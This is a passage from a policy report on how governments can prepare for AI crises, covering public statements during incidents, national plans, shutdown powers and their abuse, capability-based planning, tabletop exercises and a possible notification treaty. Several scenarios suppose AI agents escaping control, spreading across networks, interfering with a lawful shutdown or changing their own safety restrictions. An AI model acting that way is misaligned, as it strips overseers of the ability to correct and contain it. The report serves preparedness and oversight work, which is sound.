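If people can protect themselves, officials need to warn them immediately, even while the cause is unknown. If people can do nothing, the government can wait some hours for engineers to repair a software flaw, because announcing it earlier may help attackers. The government should still assume that the news will leak.

In the Australian example, the minister could say this at hour 12:

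> Last night, staff at a data centre found an AI model that should not have been there. They have disconnected the machines. One hospital's appointment system is down as a result, so patients should telephone before they travel. We do not know how the model got there, and we are checking whether there are other copies. We will report again at six o'clock, even if we have no news.

Each sentence in the minister's statement says something she knows, admits that she does not know something, or gives an instruction. She does not say that the situation is under control, because the discovery of a second copy could prove her wrong by the evening. She also does not say that an AI has escaped, because that would frighten people and may be false. She promises a time for the next report, which gives journalists less reason to guess in the meantime.

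After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, contradictory statements led far more people to leave than the governor had advised. The company played down the accident, and state and federal officials then gave different accounts of the danger. On the third day the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. The advice applied to about 3,500 people, but around 140,000 left. Their decision may have been reasonable, since they had no source they could trust and leaving was the safer choice.

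If a government falsely says "there is no danger" and then has to order a shutdown, fewer people will follow the order. Specific facts reassure people better, provided they are true. After the Medicare breach, Australians learned that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but nobody's medical records, which answered the question most of them would have asked. CNAS argues that a practised response also prevents the kind of panic after one accident that could set AI back for years, as accidents set back nuclear power.

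Naming a culprit needs more care than anything else in the statement. Chatham House favours joint attribution, in which several governments examine the evidence and publish their conclusion together, as the UK and the EU did when they blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024. A joint finding is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda, but it takes time and some people will still reject it. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how conspiracy theories grow when evidence is missing. Until governments have evidence, their spokespeople should say that the investigation is still open, even when a journalist suggests a suspect.

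### National plans in late 2026

China has gone furthest in its written plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, its National Emergency Response Plan only includes AI security in a list of areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The details are in TC260's September 2025 guide for providers of generative AI services, which recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of user inputs and model responses. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, therefore overstates what China has when it calls it the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

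The guide would not fit the Australian example well, because an unreleased model is not yet a service. Its ten categories also come from an existing Chinese standard for cybersecurity incidents. China's main advantage is probably its general emergency system, which dates from the early 2000s and already defines who is responsible and how to mobilise resources. Officials can add AI incidents to this system instead of designing a new one.

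**The United States** has voluntary guidance, an executive order and several bills, but no single plan. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to add AI to existing incident response procedures, and put NIST, the federal standards agency, in charge of working on this with industry. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still "sketching the problem space", in the words of its subtitle. The October guidance was a clear advance. It sets out what companies should do, but doesn't specify which official leads when a company fails.

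An executive order in June required agencies to design a pre-release review of advanced models. They finished by the August deadline, but the government had not published the text when *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) appeared that month. In November, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reported that a White House body had urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. The government is also short of expertise. CNAS puts the yearly budget of its centre for testing AI at about $10 million, compared with about $88 million for the British counterpart.

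**The United Kingdom** has strong expertise but an unfinished plan. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government was still developing its plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, and a new taskforce under Lord Vallance reports to the prime minister. Ministers are considering adding near-miss reporting to a cybersecurity bill before the House of Lords. Until the plan is ready, ministers would have to rely on general emergency law and existing cyber procedures.

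Australia has had the most explicit debate. Its crisis framework assigns each hazard to a minister and a department, but the list does not include AI. The Strategist argued in February 2026 that officials would use the cyber plan instead, which covers events affecting the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon would affect none of these. The wrong minister might lead the response, and the AI companies, data centre operators and safety experts who understood the problem might not be consulted. A dedicated plan would name them, list the possible responses and specify who can authorise each one. The Strategist also argued that the law on critical infrastructure should clearly cover AI computing companies.

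The Australian Government already defines a crisis broadly enough to include one caused by technology. Its cyber plan of June 2025 added a top tier for a "nationally catastrophic incident", according to The Strategist's *Preparing for cyberattacks is good; preventing them is better*. The Medicare breach also fits the cyber definition, since an intruder read internal files. Yet officials were slow to see what was new about it, which supports the call for better preparation more than for a separate plan.

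A single AI annex would be better than a separate AI plan. With a separate plan, officials would lose time deciding which one to use, as they would with a separate incident line. The leader of any emergency could activate the annex, whether the emergency began as a cyberattack, an outbreak or a blackout, and would stay in charge. The annex would contain the contacts, powers and containment measures for AI.

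### Emergency powers and the risk of abuse

A power to shut down AI models invites abuse. A government could use it to disable a service its opponents rely on, to punish a company that refused a military contract, or to help a competitor. Governments also tend to use emergency powers beyond their original purpose. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and within weeks the authorities had used it to put two dozen climate activists under house arrest.

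Chatham House accepts the need for such powers but wants triggers defined in advance, limits that courts can enforce and strict transparency. Several American proposals define their triggers poorly. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). A day later three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would include a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI objects in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that neither proposal specifies what evidence would meet the standard. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending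 catastrophic risk", which only restates the term.

The Kill Switch Act is more precise, so its faults are easier to see. It would let Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident", which includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and loss of control. This trigger is too broad in one respect, because loss of control includes a model changing a safety restriction without permission while pursuing a goal nobody intended. A coding agent that altered one setting might qualify. The trigger is also too narrow, because an incident must already have occurred. If thieves had copied a model's weights but not yet used them, the department could not act.

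The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". Its supporters cite the Hugging Face breach as a reason to pass it, but that breach began in a test, so a company's lawyers could argue that the bill would not have covered it.

It would not have helped much in the Australian example either. An order would bind only a company that offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The developer could argue that an unreleased model has no customers and no revenue, though the department could close this gap when it updates the definitions. An order would not bind the Australian hosting company in any case.

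The bill's safeguards are uneven. An order must be proportionate, and the department must consult two other senior officials before issuing it and report to Congress afterwards. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order stays in force while the department reconsiders, which is right in an emergency. But the request fails automatically if the department does not answer within five days. Orders have no expiry date, and a company that disobeys one could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

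Someone other than the official who orders an AI shutdown has to decide whether to extend it. American presidents can renew a national emergency by themselves, and they have kept the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 going for more than four decades. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a better model, because emergency regulations made under it lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. An AI shutdown order could lapse after a week unless a judge extends it, and the judge could hear secret evidence in private.

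Narrow triggers based on a list of measurable conditions also won't cover events that nobody expected. The best compromise is probably to require stronger safeguards for more drastic measures. Officials could demand records or isolate a few machines for a day on their own judgement. They could withdraw a model that hospitals use only if a condition fixed in advance had been met or a judge approved the order within 24 hours of its being issued.

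The risk of abuse would remain even if the government did not have these powers. In an emergency, ministers will call the company anyway, and they can threaten its contracts or its next merger without leaving a record. If they instead send a written order under a published law, the company can challenge it in court.

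## Testing plans and finding missing capabilities

*Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry into COVID-19, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett, 2024). Yet in 2019 many people, in Britain and abroad, believed that it was among the countries best prepared for one. A written plan is therefore weak evidence that a government can respond. Officials can compare the plan with many different scenarios to see what is missing, and rehearse it to find out what doesn't work.

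### Why planning for the likeliest scenario failed

British planners concentrated on influenza. Hallett accepts that it was the biggest predictable threat from any pathogen, but objects that they effectively ignored the others. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with one type of pandemic. Officials virtually abandoned it as soon as they had to use it. They also had no system they could quickly expand for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected.

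Two earlier coronavirus outbreaks had been warnings. SARS killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, and MERS broke out in South Korean hospitals in 2015. But Britain recorded only nine cases of the two diseases combined, so they were easy to treat as other countries' problem.

Suppose influenza has a 60 per cent chance of causing the next pandemic, and many other pathogens share the remaining 40 per cent. A plan that works only for influenza, the most likely cause, would still have a 40 per cent chance of failing. A plan that works for only one AI scenario would be more likely to fail, because no single scenario comes anywhere near 60 per cent.

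### What the British risk assessment leaves out

Britain ranks risks by likelihood and impact in a classified National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Older official guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, set the conditions for including a risk. The event had to be a credible possibility within two years, and there generally had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it in the next year. For an attack, it was enough to have evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out. Assessors could also set a risk aside if they had too little evidence to assess it.

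Mengesha and colleagues argue that the two-year horizon and the likelihood floor exclude the kind of new and uncertain risks that advanced AI poses. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), assessors now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but still only two years ahead for malicious threats, because those change faster. They would therefore look five years ahead for an AI agent escaping by accident, but only two for the theft of a model.

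A horizon is too short if it is shorter than the time needed to prepare. Suppose thieves will be able to steal and run a dangerous model in four years, and the government needs three years to pass a law and train staff. With a two-year horizon, the government starts work after two years and finishes after five, a year too late. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of a House of Lords committee that examined the system complained of a bias against unlikely but severe risks.

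Some forecasts put the likelihood of AI catastrophes well above the floor of 1 in 100,000 a year. The demand for evidence is a bigger obstacle than the floor, because there are no statistics on an event that has never happened. Assessors may therefore be unable to show that its likelihood is above the floor, even if it easily is.

The biggest gap now comes from how the government classifies AI. In 2023 the Cabinet Office narrowed the register to acute risks, meaning distinct events that may need an emergency response, but it classifies AI as a chronic risk, like climate change. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition would include loss of control. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department's own AI risk register included such scenarios. The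 government has therefore considered a sudden loss of control, but in a departmental register rather than the one that guides national planning.

The government says in its defence that it plans for consequences that many risks share. A hospital needs the same generators whether a storm or an AI agent caused the blackout. The 2026 register also added entries for digital failures and disrupted data centres. This planning would cover much of the damage in the grid example. But generators don't stop the agent, and a planner who thinks only about blackouts has no reason to ask who is allowed to disconnect it. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) says officials are reviewing the method, including whether to consider several scenarios for each risk, and will make changes from 2027.

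### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues collect very different AI crisis scenarios, work out what a government would have to do in each, and look for capabilities that are useful in many of them. They do this instead of forecasting which crisis is most likely. The method is called capability-based planning, and defence ministries have used it for decades.

They chose four classes of threat and described each with three yes-or-no questions:

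| Threat class | Questions that distinguish the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few people have access to the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does that person have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological threats | Is the outcome intended? Is the use authorised? Do only a few people have access? |
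| Cyberattacks | Is the outcome intended? Do only a few people have access? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three such questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of answers, so four classes have 32. The researchers looked for a scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe if several fit. Their paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The grid of questions is meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever worries them at the time. The United States once based its list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

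A capability, in this method, is an action applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "deployment", for example, means cutting off a model that people are already using. Assessors rate every capability in every scenario on five criteria:

- **Applicable (A):** Does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable (D):** Could a competent government improvise it in the time available?
- **Necessary (N):** Would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?
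- **Effectiveness (E):** How much would it help, from 1 (hardly at all) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis)?
- **Externalities (X):** How bad are the side effects, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years, or falls on people who faced little of the danger)?

The first three questions are scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. To avoid hindsight, assessors go through each scenario chronologically and rate a capability at the earliest point when a well-meaning government would know it should use that capability and be able to do so.

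A government then picks a decision rule. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, helps at least moderately and has no severe side effects. Dividing by the number of scenarios, n, gives the capability's score:

**Score = |{s : A = 1 ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}| / n**

Here, s is a scenario, ∧ means "and", and the vertical bars mean "the number of". The table applies the rule to invented ratings for three capabilities in four scenarios.

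| Capability | Runaway agent | Attack on the grid | Engineered virus | Rigged election | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the agencies together | E = 2, X = 1 | E = 2, X = 1 | E = 2, X = 1 | E = 1, X = 1 | 3/4 |
| Cut off a model | E = 3, X = 2 | E = 3, X = 3 | Not applicable | E = 1, X = 2 | 1/4 |
| Shut down the internet | E = 2, X = 3 | E = 2, X = 3 | Not applicable | E = 2, X = 3 | 0 |

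Cutting off the model would end the attack on the grid, but in this example hospitals everywhere depend on the same model, so the side effects would be severe and the scenario doesn't count toward the plan's score. Bringing the agencies together scores highest by a wide margin. Under a stricter rule that counts only decisive help (E = 3, with X still at most 2), bringing the agencies together would score 0 and cutting off the model would score highest, at 1/4.

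Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that never backfires, but a high score on their measure does not guarantee that. Scenarios in which a capability does severe harm don't count towards its score, but nothing is deducted for them either. A shutdown power that helps in nine out of ten scenarios and is disastrous in the tenth would score 90 per cent. Officials should therefore list the disastrous scenarios next to the score.

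### Results of the pilot

The researchers had time to rate 13 of their 65 capabilities, and judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of those in advance. Existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber threats than to loss of control or a concentration of power.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so missing just one could make the whole response fail. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each of the 12 ready, independently of the others, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of having all 12 ready. Partial preparation may therefore achieve much less than officials expect.

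Coordination among a government's own institutions and with other countries ranked highest under most decision rules. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive help. Mobilising institutions helped decisively in 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model did so in 32 per cent, the highest share. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments could start on coordination before agreeing on how much risk to accept. They suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking existing contacts with AI companies and allied regulators, neither of which costs much.

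The evidence for all this is thin. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability, and they say the ranking is tentative. Coordination was also likely to do well from the start, because most of the rules favor capabilities that are useful in almost any emergency and have few side effects. The researchers also assumed a generally competent government, so the results don't show what any particular country lacks.

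Their scenarios also lean towards fast progress in AI, and most of them will not arise if progress is slow. Weighting each scenario by its probability would correct for this, but it would require the forecasts that the method is meant to avoid.

A government could do the full exercise in only about 910 hours, or half a year's work for one person, if three experts each spent ten minutes rating each of the 1,820 pairs of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios. Britain could do this as part of its National Capabilities Assessment, which already covers 23 response capabilities. In 2026 the government set up its first team to challenge the assessment's results. But the assessment measures capabilities against the government's official worst-case scenarios, so somebody would have to add the AI scenarios.

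### How to run and score a tabletop exercise

Ratings show what experts think a government could do. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their decisions in an imagined crisis and often discover that they disagree about who has the authority to do what.

RAND has developed a simple format in its "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a session that takes two hours and needs no preparation by the participants:

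1. Between 10 and 16 people play the president's senior security officials. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and answers questions.
3. They discuss their aims and options, and recommend a course of action to the president.
4. The crisis takes a turn, usually for the worse. They get a second briefing and decide again.
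5. They look back at their earlier decisions. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

A notetaker records the discussion. Analysts then compare the notes from several sessions and pick out the questions that decisions depended on and the capabilities and plans that people wished they had. Nobody grades the participants, which is reasonable when the aim is to explore an unfamiliar problem.

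To test an existing plan, the organisers need to set targets beforehand, or everyone will go home feeling that it went well. In the example of an unreleased model on rented Australian computers, the score sheet might look like this:

| Task | Target | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an engineer at the developer | 15 minutes | 50 minutes, because the person on the list had left the company |
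| Agree on who leads | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Draft a lawful order to isolate the machines | 1 hour | Failed, because nobody could name the law |
| Warn hospitals that use the data centre | Before the shutdown | Done |

Observers who did not write the plan should fill in the record of the exercise. Someone also has to call the developer during the exercise, because a group that only discusses the call will not find out that the number is wrong. Exercises are useful because they reveal failures, and each failure needs a named person to correct it and a date for a retest.

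Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. At one exercise every three years, a government would need 12 years to rehearse one scenario from each of Mengesha and colleagues' four threat classes. Large exercises are the only way to find out whether dozens of organisations can work together, but short sessions like RAND's, held between them, can cover far more scenarios.

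### What participants found in RAND's exercises

Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, starting in spring 2025. In it, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

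Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so participants wanted a much faster way to trace such attacks.

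They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But isolation can cause harm, as it did to the hospital in the Australian example.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but they did not know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could do it. They had no list of infrastructure to disconnect first. They wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, backups for essential services and a private channel to Beijing. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone network they were counting on. Two groups discussed the public's role, and participants disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

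Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere and 17 were current or former government officials, so most were not people who would handle a real crisis. The organisers also chose participants partly for their interest in AI. The scenario itself made attribution important to some extent, because it hides the attacker's identity in the first half and reveals it in the second.

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with some groups able to trace the attack quickly. That would be a better test because it could show whether the capability that people asked for changes their decisions.

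RAND has since run exercises on other crises and in other countries. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. These national exercises are a good start, but preparing for an incident that crosses borders also requires an exercise in which the governments have to call each other.

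### The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation that the institute ran at a conference in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, or foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a hint that China might have developed AGI.

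Giving China its own players is an advantage because they can refuse a call, lie or misread a warning. When everyone in the session belongs to the same government, the facilitator decides how China responds.

One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anyone could write a plan for every possible threat, which is a good argument for building capabilities that work in many scenarios. The organisers concluded that current ways of responding to crises may not cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. They published no measurements, so this is evidence of how the problem felt to people who tried to deal with it for an afternoon or so, not of how a prepared government would perform.

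### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

The Future Society contrasts AI with aviation and nuclear safety, where exercises are compulsory and routine. The weaknesses that its experts described are easy to look for, and an official could check for most of them in a day:

| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| Staff have not trained, or have forgotten the training | Ask tonight's duty officer, without warning, what she would do in the first ten minutes |
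| Nobody has tested the contacts | Ring every number on the list at three on a Sunday morning |
| Authority is unclear | Ask two departments separately who would lead, and compare their answers |
| Nobody knows which services depend on each other | Choose one AI model and ask which hospitals would lose a service if it stopped |
| Nobody reviews incidents afterwards | Ask for the last review and for proof that someone acted on it |

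Plans for AI also go out of date unusually fast. Staff may know a procedure perfectly, but it may have been written for chatbots and make no sense for agents. The Future Society wants large developers, and large companies that use AI, to demonstrate before they release a high-risk system that they can respond to an incident. A demonstration would be more convincing than a written plan, provided that the regulator chooses the scenario.

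Britain has still not settled who should have authority in an emergency. Hallett recommended ending the system in which a single department leads preparations for emergencies that affect all of society. The Cabinet Office has strengthened its own role in such emergencies, but two years later it still described the lead department as the basis of the system. An AI crisis that began as a software fault and turned into a blackout would test whether this arrangement is adequate.

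Failing to act on the lessons is probably the most wasteful weakness, because the government has already done the work of running the exercise. Britain held a series of pandemic exercises between 2003 and 2018, and Hallett found that it had not learned enough from them. She recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and a plan of action within six, and that they regularly bring in outsiders to challenge official thinking. Britain has since held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far. The government used the early findings in a strategy it published in March 2026, but the Cabinet Office does not expect to deliver the full report until winter, probably well after the three months Hallett recommended.

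## Forms an international framework could take

However well a government prepares, it may not hear about a flaw that a foreign company has found. Only an agreement between states can oblige someone to warn it, or settle in advance how a country gets help. Governments have five main options, which they can combine. The speeds in the table are rough estimates based on how long similar agreements took.

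| Option | What states would have to do | Who would run it | How soon it could exist | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and assistance treaty | Warn other states about dangerous incidents and answer requests for help | A small office with staff on duty day and night | Within a year of a shock, or several years without one | A state stays silent and nobody finds out |
| Framework convention with protocols | Agree on aims first, then on licences and limits | A new council, a scientific commission and an agency that monitors compliance | Several years, and longer for the binding parts | The leading AI states stay out, or never agree on the protocols |
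| Draft treaty kept ready for a crisis | Nothing until they adopt it | The governments that write it | A year or two to draft, then months to adopt | The crisis does not fit the draft |
| Protocols in existing bodies | Follow the body's procedure when AI causes trouble in its field | The Financial Stability Board, the UN's technology office and others | Months | Each body covers its own field and nobody covers the rest |
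| Network of AI security institutes | Lend experts and share test results | The institutes | Months | The institutes can advise but not give orders |

### What Chernobyl exposed

The best precedent for a notification and assistance treaty is a pair of conventions from 1986. On 26 April that year, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and other countries found out from their own instruments. In an account for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Salo writes that Sweden and Finland announced raised radiation levels on 28 April. There were rumours at first that a Swedish plant was the source, but the weather indicated a source in the Soviet Union, and the mix of radioactive substances suggested a reactor accident rather than a bomb. Moscow confirmed the accident that evening.

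The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1984, and the Soviet Union had helped to write them. *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that the head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay in reporting the Chernobyl accident on a failure to understand its scale and to realise that the contamination would cross the border. Asked what a treaty would have changed, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, said that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

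The negotiators based the new notification treaty on the guidelines, which is partly why they needed only about four months. Fifty countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed both conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification treaty took effect a month later, since it needed only three states to join. It now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

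### What the 1986 conventions require

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if the release may affect safety in another country. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected. This duty covers accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction as well as at its own plants. The state then sends what it knows about the cause, the likely course of the accident, the weather and the protective measures, and updates this as it learns more. Every member names a contact point that someone answers at all hours, and the IAEA passes the warning on to the other members.

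The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) is much less demanding. A member state can ask any other for help, even if the accident happened outside its territory. The other state must answer promptly but can refuse. If it agrees, the requesting state directs the work on its own territory and pays for it, unless the assisting state waives the cost.

The treaty also deals with practical matters that would otherwise take days to negotiate. Members tell the IAEA beforehand which experts and equipment they could send. The country receiving help normally gives foreign experts immunity from arrest and lawsuits, lets their equipment in duty-free, and returns it afterwards. An AI specialist who has to examine a foreign hospital's computers would need similar protection, because without it her employer's lawyers might not let her do the work.

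Governments left out several things they could not agree on:

- **Weapons.** The notification treaty covers military reactors but not nuclear weapons. Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl’s Legacy* reported during the talks that the great powers opposed any duty to report fallout from weapons tests. The five nuclear powers merely promised to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour.
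- **Smaller accidents.** The Netherlands wanted states to report every accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant. The conference left this for later discussion, so such reports are voluntary.
- **Compensation.** West European governments put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to pay.
- **Penalties.** A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only after as much as a year of talks, and a state can opt out of both when it joins.

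The treaty's worst weakness is that the state where an accident happens judges whether it could matter to other states. If the treaty had already been in force, Soviet officials could still have excused their delay by saying they thought no other state would be affected.

An AI treaty could copy much of the 1986 text, with a few changes:

| Question | Nuclear notification treaty | Possible AI version |
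|---|---|---|
| Which events must a state report? | Accidents whose radiation may affect safety abroad | Incidents and serious hazards that may cause harm abroad, or that nobody can stop without foreign help |
| Whose accidents count? | The state's own, and those of companies under its jurisdiction | The same, including models that companies use only internally |
| Who gets the warning? | States that may suffer, and the IAEA, which informs the others | Every member, through a shared duty office |
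| How fast? | "Forthwith" | Within hours of the company's report, even if much is still unknown |
| What should the warning contain? | Time, place, cause, weather and protective measures | The model and version, the affected accounts or software, and how to stop the harm |
| What is voluntary? | Smaller accidents | Near misses |

Like the international health rules, such a treaty would bind only states, so each member would have to require its companies to report to its government. The United States would then have had to warn Australia about the Medicare breach once OpenAI reported it.

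Three countries could start such a treaty, as in 1986. If neither the United States nor China joined, the members would miss most of the warnings they needed, though they could still exchange reports from their own hospitals, banks and cyber agencies.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Sweden did not have to rely on Soviet honesty, because radiation drifts across borders and instruments can detect it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, although Russia denied responsibility. An AI agent leaves no similar physical trace, so a state that kept quiet about an AI incident might never be caught. The treaty would therefore depend much more on whistleblowers and on victims comparing their records.

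Distance also offers less protection than it does against nuclear fallout, which thins out as it spreads. A stolen model works just as well after being copied to a thousand computers, so warning only neighbouring countries would be of little use.

Many writers want to go further and set up an "IAEA for AI" that inspects developers. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium and check the amounts against a country's records. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent to these measurable materials, so an agency for AI would copy the institution without the knowledge it relies on. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports another objection, that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI the way they agreed on the dangers of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

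*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. It treats the difference between software and nuclear material as one of degree, and points out that the IAEA also started small. The agency's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to it. This is a fair reply for training, because the largest models need buildings full of specialised chips that an inspector could count. It is less convincing for a finished model, which a thief can carry away on a few disks.

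These objections apply mostly to inspection. A state can report that an AI agent has broken into a foreign port without measuring the model's abilities, so a notification treaty could work long before anyone knew how to run an inspection agency.

### A framework convention

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach. States would first sign a treaty on shared aims and how to make decisions, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. They could agree on an urgent protocol without first settling, for example, how to share the profits from AI.

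The first protocol would deal with catastrophes such as AI-designed weapons and loss of control. It would sort AI systems by how much danger they pose to the whole world:

- **Negligible risk:** No common rules apply.
- **Manageable risk:** Everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence, under common standards.
- **Tolerable risk:** Only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
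- **Unacceptable risk:** Nobody may build it until adequate safeguards exist.

A political council would set the boundaries, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write the standards and monitor compliance, and a separate body would settle disputes.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for assessing such risks are in their infancy. They want regulators to use the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range when scientists disagree. If estimates of a model's chance of causing a global catastrophe ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 a year, the highest estimate would probably lead to a ban. The developer and its government would then dispute what counts as reasonable.

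A nuclear plant's risk of severe core damage, for example, typically has to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. That limit would be far too lax for a global catastrophe. If 50 AI systems each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century would be 39 per cent.

The protocol would not have helped in the grid example, because a program that balances electricity supply does not endanger the whole world and would not need a licence. Crisis response would need its own protocol, which might take a long time to put in place. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on ozone two years after its framework convention, but the climate convention dates from 1992 and the first binding targets for cutting emissions did not take effect until 2005. AI is probably closer to climate change, because the ozone treaties dealt with a small group of chemicals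 for which industry could find substitutes.

### Using institutions that already exist

Governments could act sooner through existing organisations. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities, mainly from the G20 group of large economies. Chatham House suggests extending the FSB's crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and having the UN's technology office write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. Neither step would require a new treaty.

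If a data centre failure stopped banks from checking payments for fraud, the FSB could help regulators in different countries decide together whether to block payments. It could not help a foreign hospital that lost its AI service in the same failure. The UN office could cover more fields, but it has no power over companies and no staff to send to a hospital. Someone would still have to decide which body leads when an incident spreads from one field to another.

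AI security institutes in several countries formed an international network in 2024. Chatham House wants it to host rapid-response teams, like those the WHO assembles for outbreaks. The first teams would come from countries that already trust each other enough to share intelligence. They could try to reproduce a flaw within hours and tell every member how to contain it. But China was not a founding member, so a team investigating a Chinese model might get no help from its developer.

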